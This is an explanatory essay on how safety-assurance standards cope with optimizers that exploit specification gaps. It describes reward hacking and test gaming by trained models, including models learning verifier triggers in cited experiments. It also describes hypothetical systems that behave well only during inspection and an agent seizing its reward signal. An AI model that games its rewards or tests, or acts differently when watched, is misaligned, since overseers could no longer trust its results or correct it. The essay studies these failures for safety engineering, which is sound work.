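# Process assurance and systems that search for loopholes in their specifications

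## What process assurance does and what an optimizer is

Process assurance is justified confidence in a system that comes from how people specified, designed, reviewed, tested and changed it. Engineers rely on it where a failure can kill and where nobody can observe the finished product for long enough to learn how often it fails. Railway signalling, chemical plants, aircraft and cars depend on it. Lifecycle standards prescribe the required activities and records, from the first concept to retirement. The general standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, and DO-178C covers airborne software.

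These standards were developed for products whose behaviour people wrote out by hand. Machine learning often produces a controller by having a program try many behaviours and keep those that score well. Engineers and AI researchers disagree about whether process assurance can still justify confidence in such a product, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what each step of the assurance process does.

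### The steps of the lifecycle

IEC 61508 has sixteen phases. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, sorts them into four groups: analysis and requirements, design and installation, planning, and operation with modification. A chemical reactor whose pressure can rise too high can show how they connect.

Hazard analysis comes first. The analysts receive a description of the equipment, its ordinary control system and its surroundings. They usually hold a workshop where people who design, operate and maintain such plants go through the description with checklists and ask what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. The analysts then pass on a list of hazardous events with an estimated risk for each. If a risk exceeds what the company or the authorities will accept, somebody has to reduce it to an acceptable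 level.

The next team turns that list into a safety requirements specification, which mainly lists safety functions. A safety function is a separate function that brings equipment to a safe state when it detects a dangerous condition. The specification also states how dependable each safety function must be. For example, it requires the software to shut the reactor down when pressure is high, which engineers call a trip.

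Designers receive the specification and refine it level by level. In Lundteigen's worked example, the architecture document names the input module that reads the pressure, the safety controller that runs the logic and the output module that commands the valve. The detailed design specifies the rack, card and channel. Programmers write or configure the code last. Colleagues review the documents and walk through the design to find where it departs from the specification. Assessors who took no part in the project also spot-check the main documents and interview staff, usually over a day or two. Under IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, no plant may start up until this assessment is done.

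Verification compares the output of a phase with what that phase received. If the specification sets the trip at 40 bar, for example, a verifier checks that the code acts at 40 bar. Validation checks whether 40 bar was the right figure and whether the trip protects the real reactor and its pipework. Some validation can be done early, on the specification, but the overall validation takes place at the plant after long tests before start-up.

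The operators then receive a validated system, with procedures for testing and maintaining it, and may run it for thirty years. They log and classify failures, and periodically recompute how likely the safety function is to fail when the plant needs it. If that probability is too high, they test more often or replace parts. Their records are used in the last step, change control. When someone requests new firmware, a different setpoint or a replacement transmitter, a change team looks for any reason to refuse. If it finds none, it decides how to proceed, which often means sending the work back to an earlier phase, as when a new setpoint means the hazard analysis has to be reopened.

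People at each step work from the document they receive, so a mistake in the requirements carries through to later steps. A verifier who compares code with a wrong specification will pass code that is wrong in the same way. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorted 34 control-system incidents by primary cause. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the largest category at 44%, followed by changes after commissioning (20%), design and implementation (15%), operation and maintenance (15%), and installation (6%). The sample is small and old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats the analysis unchanged from 1995.

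*What Went Wrong?*, in its chapter *Control*, describes such a mistake at a site that used its water supply for firefighting. A low-pressure alarm was supposed to warn staff when the supply failed so that they could bring in another. Someone shut off the supply in error, but pressure stayed trapped in the line and the alarm did not sound. The specification required the alarm to detect low pressure, but its designers had wanted it to detect that there was no water. A specification gap is a behaviour that satisfies the written requirement, objective or test but misses the intention behind it.

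### Random and systematic failure

The standards call failures from wear and breakage, such as a valve sticking because it has corroded, random hardware failures. Makers can estimate their rate by counting them across thousands of similar valves. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or manufacture. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety equipment that engineers usually cite as TR 5469, repeats IEC's definition, in which a definite cause produces the failure deterministically and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures, documentation or something similar can remove it. Fitting a new unit of the same model does not help, because the new unit contains the same mistake.

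IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic, but statistics still have a place in software, as Peter Ladkin explains in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*. A program that fails on some input will fail on that input every time, but the inputs may well arrive at random, and then the failures do too. Their frequency depends on the operational profile, the distribution of demands that the system meets in real use. The water alarm, for example, had its fault from the day it was installed, but the fault had no effect until someone closed the wrong valve.

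The standards specify how dependable a safety function must be with a safety integrity level, or SIL. Each level has two target ranges for dangerous failures, one for functions used less than once a year on average and one for functions used frequently or continuously.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
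| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the reactor's pressure climbs too high once a year and the trip fails once in 200 demands, which is SIL 2. Then the trip will fail to stop the high pressure about once in 200 years.

An engineer can calculate whether a design falls in its band when failures come from worn parts such as valves, but this mostly does not work for design mistakes. There is no population of independent mistakes to count, and every copy of a program shares the same ones. Nor can anyone measure the failure rate by running the system, because SIL 4 in continuous use means at most one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours, which is over 11,000 years. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, traces the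 integrity level to HSE guidelines whose writers thought software failures could not be treated probabilistically and offered the level as an alternative.

So the committees graded the effort by level, and at a higher level the developer must use more techniques or use them more thoroughly. IEC 61508, for example, requires project management at every level, but the required effectiveness is low at SIL 1 and SIL 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. It makes no recommendation about mathematical proof methods at SIL 1 but recommends them from SIL 2 upwards. The automotive standard has a similar scale from A to D. It makes no recommendation for or against independent parallel redundancy at levels A and B, and highly recommends it at D.

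In the draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the committee concedes that in general nobody can quantify the probability of systematic failure. The draft still lets a developer who has met all the requirements claim the target failure rate for a safety function. The committee says the requirements are based on experience and judgement from industrial practice.

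Bishop objects that no technical basis links the recommended techniques to the failure rates, and that the link could hold at best on average. He works through a real project that followed a SIL 1 process. The team wrote 200,000 lines of code and found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. From the trend in discoveries Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. He then applied a worst-case bound on the failure rate λ,

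λ ≤ N / (eT),

where N is the number of remaining faults, T the hours of testing and e about 2.718. The bound assumes that the operational profile stays the same and that the team fixes each fault the first time it causes a failure. After 1,060 hours of testing, it allowed a dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 asks for at least 100,000 hours between them. In the event the equipment ran for 3,000 hours with no dangerous failure, and other protections around the software meant that the whole system met its safety target anyway. But 3,000 hours is nowhere near enough to establish SIL 1, and compliance with the process did not establish it either.

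The inference from careful work to rare failure therefore depends on a track record. ISO/IEC describe existing knowledge about avoiding systematic failures in non-AI systems as robust. Nearly all of those systems are passive. A system is passive if nobody selected its behaviour by search against the criteria used to specify or test it, and if it does not itself search for ways to satisfy those criteria. The reactor trip and the water alarm are both passive.

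### What an optimizer is and where it can sit

An optimizer is a process that generates candidate behaviours, scores them against an objective and keeps the high scorers. It does not need to be aware or to want to cheat. When an optimizer exploits a gap in its specification, this is usually called specification gaming, or reward hacking if the specification is a training reward.

ISO/IEC give a small example in clause 8.4.3.1 of their report. A surveillance camera sweeps an area, and its training reward counts detections of people. The camera learns to follow a person around with its sensors, because that keeps the detections coming, and it may miss critical events elsewhere. This is an illustration, with no trial behind it, but the incentive is easy to work out. Suppose the area has eight sectors, the camera spends one second on each, and a single person is present and standing still. A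 steady sweep detects that person once every eight seconds. A camera that stops on the person scores eight times as much and leaves seven sectors unwatched. The owner wanted surveillance of the whole area, and the reward never mentioned it. (ISO/IEC's suggestions for a remedy include a second, independent system that verifies the reward claims.)

The search that finds this behaviour can happen in training. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the program varies the camera's movements and strengthens whatever brought more reward. When training ends, the search stops and the camera's tendency to follow people is fixed. Any tester who puts a person in front of the camera and watches the other sectors will then see this tendency.

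A developer's choice among candidates can have the same effect as rewarding detections, even if no candidate was ever given that reward. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that training can give a different result each time, even on the same data. Imagine a team that trains twenty camera controllers, runs each for a week in a test yard and ships the one with the most detections. One controller happens to linger on people, and it wins. The team did the searching when it ranked the controllers, which did not search for anything themselves. The team may then file the week's results as evidence that the camera works, even though it used those same results to choose the controller.

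The third possibility is a deployed agent that plans. The camera's software predicts how many detections would follow from each way the camera could turn over the next minute, then chooses the option with the most. This search continues after validation, in whatever surroundings the camera is used. If a shop across the road leaves a television on all night, and the detector counts faces on a screen, the planner can keep the camera pointed at the television, which was not there when the testers visited. One product can also combine all three possibilities, as when a developer picks a trained planning agent from a batch.

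Optimization overlaps somewhat with ordinary engineering, since programmers also revise code until it passes its tests. But a programmer knows what a reactor trip is for and will usually discard a version that passes for a silly reason, whereas an optimizer uses only the score.

### The dispute

Defenders of process assurance hold that a gamed objective is one more specification fault. Salay and colleagues reviewed the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 and identified five areas where it needed to treat machine learning differently. They considered a self-driving car that loses reward for driving too close to other vehicles, and that exploits a weakness in its sensors to avoid registering how close it is. They wrote that this hazard may be unique to machine learning, but that it traces back to a fault and so fits within the existing ISO 26262 guidelines. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made a broader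 claim in 2021, quoted by Steven Byrnes in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He argued that the safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough to make AI safe, and that rejecting them wholesale was among the dumbest mistakes a group of clever people had ever made. On this view, the existing process can handle a gamed objective because hazard analysts look for the fault, specifiers fix it, testers check the result, and change control deals with what they missed.

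Critics answer that these steps rest on the assumption that a product does not search its own specification for exploits. Byrnes, a physicist, worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm that built devices such as a sensor package for a solar probe. He says his colleagues were confident in a device because they knew exactly what it should do in every situation that mattered, and had models, checked in detail against tests, that predicted it would. For an AI that founds and runs a company by itself, he argues, nobody can say in advance what it should be doing on a given day. He thinks a capable system trying to get things done would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, however long. He still calls the engineering practices the bare minimum, but says that nobody yet knows how to apply them to an AI of this kind.

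The text of the standards suggests that they cover specification faults. The camera's failure fits IEC's definition of systematic failure quite well, because a new lens or motor will not fix it but a different reward might. IEC also says, in an answer reproduced in Omron's *Is IEC 61508 Only Concerned About Ensuring Safety By Improving Reliability?*, that correct specification of the safety functions matters as well as their integrity.

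The other question is whether the standards' methods will find faults before a search reaches them. The standards cover the kind of fault the water alarm had, but its designers still missed it. Answering the question for an optimizer requires comparing the faults that workshops, reviews and tests find with those the search finds, since no definition can settle it. Salay and colleagues' argument about the car concerns coverage, while Byrnes's argument about loopholes concerns what a search will find, so a reader could accept both. Achiam's claim needs a favourable answer to both questions. Whether the methods find faults first may also depend on where the optimizer is, because testers can take their time examining a trained camera, but a planning camera keeps producing behaviour that no tester has seen.

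## How search makes a rare specification gap a likely outcome

Whether a search gets to a fault before the testers do depends largely on how many candidates it tries. Suppose a fraction q of the behaviours an optimizer generates exploits a specification gap, and each of these outscores every honest behaviour. A single candidate is honest with probability 1 − q. If the optimizer draws its candidates independently, all n of them are honest with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Otherwise at least one exploits the gap, and since exploits score highest, the optimizer keeps one. The probability of that is

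P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is one in a million, a behaviour picked without looking at its score has a one-in-a-million chance of being an exploit. A search of 1,000 candidates ends in an exploit 0.1% of the time, a search of a million 63% of the time, and a search of ten million 99.995% of the time. A tester who examined 1,000 behaviours at random would have a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the gap were ten times rarer, a search ten times as long would have about the same chance of ending in an exploit.

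The formula applies only if the gap exists, the optimizer can reach it, and exploiting it scores higher than doing the task as intended. The optimizer can reach the gap if q is above zero for the candidates it generates. The surveillance camera easily meets these conditions, because random movements will sometimes linger on a person, and lingering raises the score. The water alarm also had a gap, but nothing was searching for it.

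### Whether a gap exists

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer can safely optimize a stand-in, or proxy, for the reward that really matters. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the reward that policy π collects on average. They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

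J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′).

In other words, somewhere among the available policies there is a change that improves the proxy score and makes things worse in truth.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 against 2). If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 for the owner. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, averages 1 on both,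 so it scores higher on the proxy but is worth less to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if the proxy or the true reward is constant, or if the two rank every policy in the same order. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward defines a direction of improvement. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change of policy raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other. This remains true among policies that already score well on the proxy, because the same small changes are available there.

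So only an objective that specifies the complete true ranking closes every gap. But the theorem counts every misordered pair, including pairs where the loss is trivial and pairs that no search would come across. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". For any finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. Whether a system exploits a gap depends on whether its search can reach the gap and how much exploiting it would raise the system's score.

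### How much search it takes to do harm

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of how optimizing against a proxy affects the true objective. Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then optimize the language model against its scores. Gao and colleagues needed a true objective they could measure easily, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked the large model's score, which they call the gold score.

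One of their methods was best-of-n: generate n answers and keep the one the proxy scores highest. This is the independent search of the formula. The other was reinforcement learning. With both, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on climbing. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the original model. With d as its square root, the gold scores fitted

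best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Larger proxies had smaller β and so tolerated more optimization. They fixed the best-of-n curve using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then ran one of 60,000, and the curve predicted it well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning form also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

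For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so raising n from 1,000 answers to 60,000 increases d, the square root of the divergence, only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model, but it also has to move further than best-of-n to do the same damage.

Why the curve turns down at all is a question about the error, the difference between the proxy score and the true value. Gao and colleagues work out the mildest case. If the true value and the error are independent and both follow the normal bell curve, then the expected true value of a candidate rises in a straight line with its proxy score, with slope

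Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)).

If the proxy's errors are just luck, part of the search is wasted on answers it happens to overrate, but more search never makes the results worse. In the paper's own experiments, more search did eventually make the results worse, so the errors cannot have been just luck. The paper attributes most of the decline to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after it has stopped helping.

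The effect of search depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur compared with very large true values. Suppose each candidate's true value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the search keeps the candidate with the highest proxy score. In one version, every proxy score includes a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. In the other, the proxy is exactly right except for one candidate in a million, which scores 10 points too high.

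| Candidates searched | True value of the winner, normal errors | True value of the winner, rare 10-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 million | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 1 billion | 4.3 | 3.2 |

With 1,000 candidates, the second proxy is better, and it would score much higher on any ordinary test of accuracy. With ten million, it is much worse, because the search has almost certainly found candidates with the rare error. With a billion, the search has found about a thousand of these candidates and can choose the best of them, so it does as well as the search of 1,000 did. When a rare error has a fixed size, the search needs 1/q times as many candidates to do equally well, which in this case is a million times as many.

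If errors in the score have no upper limit and a heavy tail, the highest-scoring candidate is on average no better than one picked at random. For example, if the chance of an error above z falls off only as 1/z², the largest error among a million candidates is around 1,000, while the largest true value is about 5. The candidate with the largest error therefore wins, whatever its true value. If large errors also tend to go with bad behaviour, the winner is on average worse than a random pick.

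*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that some gap between intention and objective is inevitable, that a developer cannot locate in advance the point where more optimization begins to hurt, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. The best support for this position is that typical cases don't reveal the shape of a distribution's tail. Gao and colleagues could find that point only because they had a gold score. But not knowing where the point lies doesn't show that it is near, and the paper's view that severe failure is plausibly the default needs evidence about the errors in real objectives.

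### What happens in training on faulty checkers

Much of that evidence dates from 2026 and concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a language model answers questions, a program called a verifier checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers the verifier accepts. Verifiers make mistakes; for instance, a set of unit tests may pass a program that has a bug.

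Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and concluded that whether the model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. If the verifier wrongly accepts with probability ρ⁺ and wrongly rejects with probability ρ⁻, regardless of what the answer looks like, the learning signal shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ and still points the right way as long as that number is positive. In one study they cite, researchers flipped the reward on 40% of questions, and a model still climbed from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, against 76% with clean rewards. (Another model collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance has limits.)

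Models can learn to exploit verifier errors that depend on the answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. In one run, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with it and mostly went on to do the arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under the clean verifier. In another run, the trigger was "python". The model learned to write something that looked like Python code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage followed the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its advantage.

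The formula holds q fixed, but in training, a model that receives reward for an exploit produces it more often at the next step. In Egashira and colleagues' runs with a verifier that accepted answers merely close to the right one, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. However, training can't reinforce a behaviour until it has occurred. These runs generated 256 answers per step, so a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance would first occur after roughly 3,900 steps on average. A training run can therefore end before the model finds a very rare gap, but if the model does find it, the exploit can quickly become common.

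Payoff is also relative. A verifier that only accepts or rejects pays the same for an exploit as for a correct answer. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result about training that includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. At the optimum of that objective,

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the original model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Two answers with equal reward keep the odds they had in the original model. Rejected answers become rarer, but exploits gain nothing on correct answers. On this account training filters the model's answers, and the share of exploits among the accepted ones is whatever the original model had.

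Real training also departs from this because one set of parameters serves every question. Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem. They kept the verifier's error rate fixed and varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, this fell to 2.5%, because training on the problems that rejected an answer made that answer less likely. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%. That average is too noisy to count as a rise, but with learning steps three times as large, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 points on average. A loophole that works on many problems thus survives training much better than one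 that works on only a few. It therefore matters which verifier errors are fixed, and two patches that removed equally many errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

Most of these experiments planted the errors, but in others, models exploited the verifier with less help. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles that called for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained on verifiable rewards often just listed each train's direction, which the verifier accepted, and models without such training did not do this. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared an exact reward with verifiers that accept too much, and one of those verifiers reduced true performance in every replication run.

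The best evidence on the other side is a preregistered experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained two versions of the same small coding model on the same 250 tasks. One was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. The original tests rewarded many wrong programs, and close to half of these rewards went to code with real bugs. Yet the two versions finished only 0.2 percentage points apart on new tasks. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow after the first steps, and the untrained model already produced the same errors. Training here behaved much like Li and colleagues' filter. The wrong programs were genuine attempts at the tasks that happened to pass, and they shared no common trick, so it is not surprising that training had no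 trick to reinforce. Zhang trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps, so the results are weak evidence about large models and long training.

According to Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, no monitor that reads only the training logs can distinguish a run in which every accepted answer is correct from one in which some are wrong. The verifier returns the same rewards either way, so the model trains in the same way and leaves the same logs. The researchers also trained a language model to replace digits by rule, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Acceptance reached 99.4% and correctness fell to 2.2%, though they had taught the model some exploits beforehand. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers for actual correctness and corrected the training accordingly, correctness reached 95.2%.

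A penalty for moving away from the original model, such as a KL penalty, cannot replace such audits, because it contains no information about correctness. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that Moya and colleagues cite, states in its title that a KL penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed errors in the reward. A complete and honest record of training is therefore not evidence that the objective was right, and process assurance also needs someone to bring in knowledge of correctness from outside.

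### Three pressures on assurance

So far the search has used only the objective. An assurance process adds its own checks, and their value depends on whether the search can use them too.

Suppose first that the optimizer can't use the test results. The camera controller is trained on detections, and afterwards an independent tester checks whether it watches all eight sectors. Say this test catches 99% of the controllers that exploit the gap. Search has made an exploit likely, but the test works as well on this controller as it would on any other product with the same fault. If the controller fails, the team has learned about a real fault. In this case, search puts pressure only on the objective.

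If the team discards the failed controller and keeps training new ones until one passes, the test becomes part of the search. Of all candidates, one in a million exploits the gap and 1% of those slip past the test, so one in a hundred million does both. A search of a hundred million candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The test only multiplies the number of candidates needed for that chance by 100. A team can run this kind of search without intending to, by ranking candidates by their acceptance-test results or by repeatedly patching a system against a fixed set of tests.

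A system that models its assessors creates a third kind of pressure, which the number of candidates no longer describes well. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) describes a hypothetical model called Alex that understands how its developers train it and how they think. Its best strategy for reward, while people are in control, is to appear safe at all times. Cotra calls this playing the training game. If the camera's software could tell an inspection from an ordinary night, it could sweep all eight sectors during the inspection and follow people the rest of the time. The 99% figure would then apply only to inspections, and more inspections of the same sort would not show how the camera behaves on other nights.

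These pressures call for different remedies. Keeping tests out of the developer's selection loop addresses the second but not the third. Rewriting the objective helps with the first, but if the new objective also has a gap, the search starts again. Gao and colleagues made this distinction in 2022, when they wrote that their models were not powerful enough to actively manipulate the proxy and warned that their curves might not hold for models that were.

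### Whether the pressure is adversarial

People who think specification gaming defeats ordinary engineering often compare it to computer security, where an intelligent attacker looks for flaws. Others reply that training has no attacker. The word "adversarial" covers several claims here, and some could be true even if others are false.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues for what the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the security mindset, the habit of asking how things can be made to fail. In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, he writes that a cryptographic design that withstands every attack an opponent can think of is harder to achieve and to confirm than a bridge design that stands up. He illustrates a similar difficulty in AI with Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that a system rewarded for compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. Such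 a system could score far better by building devices that encrypt streams of zeros and then reveal the key, since the data look random until the key allows them to be compressed to almost nothing.

That example has no enemy, and Yudkowsky doesn't think one is needed. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, an essay from 2024, quotes him: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." A system is much easier to build safely if it enters strange states only by accident than if something selects for those states. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked with Yudkowsky, made the underlying point in his essay *Optimization Amplifies*. A discrepancy small enough to ignore in ordinary use can become large once something optimizes over it, and the selection formula is a special case of this.

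The 2024 essay describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations that had few adults. Some populations became less fertile, some developed more slowly, and others ate more of their eggs and larvae. Nothing in the experiment was working against Wade. Selection favored any trait that kept the number of adults low, whether or not it was the restrained breeding one might have hoped for.

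Garrabrant's argument therefore applies equally to search on the objective and search on the tests, because a test is another target to score against. It doesn't require the system to model its assessors. Yudkowsky's argument also covers systems that do. Arbital's central illustration is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes a reward signal and would seize control of the signal from its programmers rather than earn it. Such an agent needs to represent the programmers and what they would do.

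Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, gave the best-known reply in 2023. He wrote that a security defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But he considers a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time close to a full solution, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, does not adapt to defeat the method. He accepts that a misaligned AI would be an opponent once it existed, but argues that a possible future opponent does not interfere with today's training, so the sensible aim is to avoid building one.

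This seems right as an argument about systems that model their assessors, since nothing is reading the test plan until such a system exists. As an argument about search on the objective, it works only when bad models don't score higher than good ones. Suppose 1% of training runs produce a bad model. If bad models score no better than good ones, a developer has a 99% chance of getting a good model, whether they train one or pick the best of a hundred. If bad models score higher, picking the best of a hundred gives a bad one 63% of the time. The decay that Pope associates with attackers can also happen without them. Egashira and colleagues' verifier went from rejecting most wrong answers to accepting nearly all of them within about 50 steps, with only gradient descent working against it. However, Pope was writing about instilling values, which is not the same as satisfying a verifier, and Zhang's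 flat error rates show that the decay is far from universal. Pope has himself described building an AI that doesn't game its specifications as the real research question, so on this pressure he and his critics differ mainly about how hard the problem is.

The 2024 essay tries to extend the security argument. It claims that a developer relies on assumptions about what a system will not learn, and that a sufficiently good learner will discover which of these are false. The developer would then prefer a weaker learner, and to that extent the developer and the system are at odds. This argument applies mostly to systems that model their assessors. A commenter objected that false assumptions can ruin a reactor or an aircraft control system that understands nothing, and that a system may notice a false assumption without acting on it. Both points are fair. The essay establishes only that better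 learning makes some false assumptions more dangerous, such as the belief that a system cannot tell when someone is testing it.

Rohin Shah, who also prefers to avoid building opponents, concedes that even if nothing works against the developers during training, a chance failure there could produce a system that does. Such a failure would be hard to correct afterwards, so he concludes that developers need very low failure rates in a process without an adversary. Safety engineers are used to such requirements, but this failure is systematic, and they have no good way to calculate its rate.

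## Requirements, traceability and proof

Safety engineers try to prevent systematic failures by getting the requirements right and linking everything else in the project to them. They call this traceability, and it means recording where each item came from. For the reactor, the hazard analysts number the hazard "vessel bursts from high pressure", and the requirement to trip at 40 bar cites that number. The design of the safety controller cites the requirement, and the code that compares the pressure with 40 cites the design. A test that feeds in a reading of 41 bar also cites the requirement. Large projects keep these links in specialised software.

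An assessor can follow the links in both directions. Starting from the hazards, they may find one that no requirement addresses, or a requirement that nobody has coded or tested. Starting from the code, they may find a function that serves no requirement, which somebody then has to justify. In aviation, the links can extend to object code, the instructions the processor runs. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* explains that DO-178C requires this for Level A software, the most critical class. For this software, developers must separately verify any compiler-generated instructions they can't trace to the source code.

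Traceability finds missing links and unexplained additions, but every link can be in place even when the top-level requirement is wrong. According to a report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the stated purpose of DO-178C is to produce software that "performs its intended function". But a verifier can check the software only against the part of that intention that someone wrote down.

The method therefore relies on the assumption that engineers have fully specified how a component behaves and can verify each refinement against its specification. Salay and colleagues report that Spanfelner and colleagues identified this assumption in ISO 26262, and aerospace standards rest on it too. If the specification is incomplete, engineers can still show that the code meets the requirement, but they cannot conclude that the hazard is under control.

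Machine learning violates the assumption when training examples replace the specification, since no set of examples covers every case. Salay and colleagues think some levels can still be specified. A team can require a car to identify pedestrians, trace that requirement to the hazard of hitting one, and write careful requirements for the training data. But nobody can write a complete rule for what counts as a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues recommend ordinary programming wherever a full specification is possible, and partial specifications elsewhere, such as a rule that pedestrians are under nine feet tall, which would remove some false detections.

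Engineers have long worked with incomplete specifications, because programmers who know a product's purpose fill many of the gaps. An optimizer doesn't fill them, so a gap that never mattered before can determine what it produces.

### A sorting routine that returns an empty list

A sorting routine is about as easy to specify as software gets. Suppose a developer wants a routine that takes a list *a* and returns a list *b* in ascending order, and writes this postcondition, a condition that must hold when the routine finishes:

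for all positions i < j in b, b[i] ≤ b[j].

A routine that ignores *a* and returns an empty list satisfies the specification as written, because an empty list has no two elements that could be out of order. A proof checker will correctly accept this routine for every possible input.

The developer might respond by requiring *b* to be as long as *a*, but a list of zeros would still pass. Requiring *b* to contain the same distinct values as *a* rules out the zeros, but the routine can still change how often each value appears. The next table shows how many outputs each version permits for the input [2, 1, 2], among all lists of at most three digits.

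| Postcondition | Permitted outputs | Example of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 286 | [ ] |
| Sorted, same length | 220 | [0, 0, 0] |
| Sorted, same length, same distinct values | 2 | [1, 1, 2] |
| Sorted, every value as often as in the input | 1 | none |

No wrong list of numbers can pass the last version, since a list of numbers has only one sorted arrangement. It does not specify how long the routine may take or whether it may overwrite the caller's original list. If the items are customer records sorted by surname, it also does not specify the order of two people called Smith.

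A programmer asked to write a sorting routine would almost certainly have satisfied the last version of the specification even if the developer had written only the first. The omission would have done no harm, and the proof would have looked just as good.

### Program repair and the deleted code

Programs that repair other programs were an early example of this effect. GenProg, the best known of them, took software with a known bug and a set of tests, at least one of which failed. It generated random changes to the code and kept those that made every test pass. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

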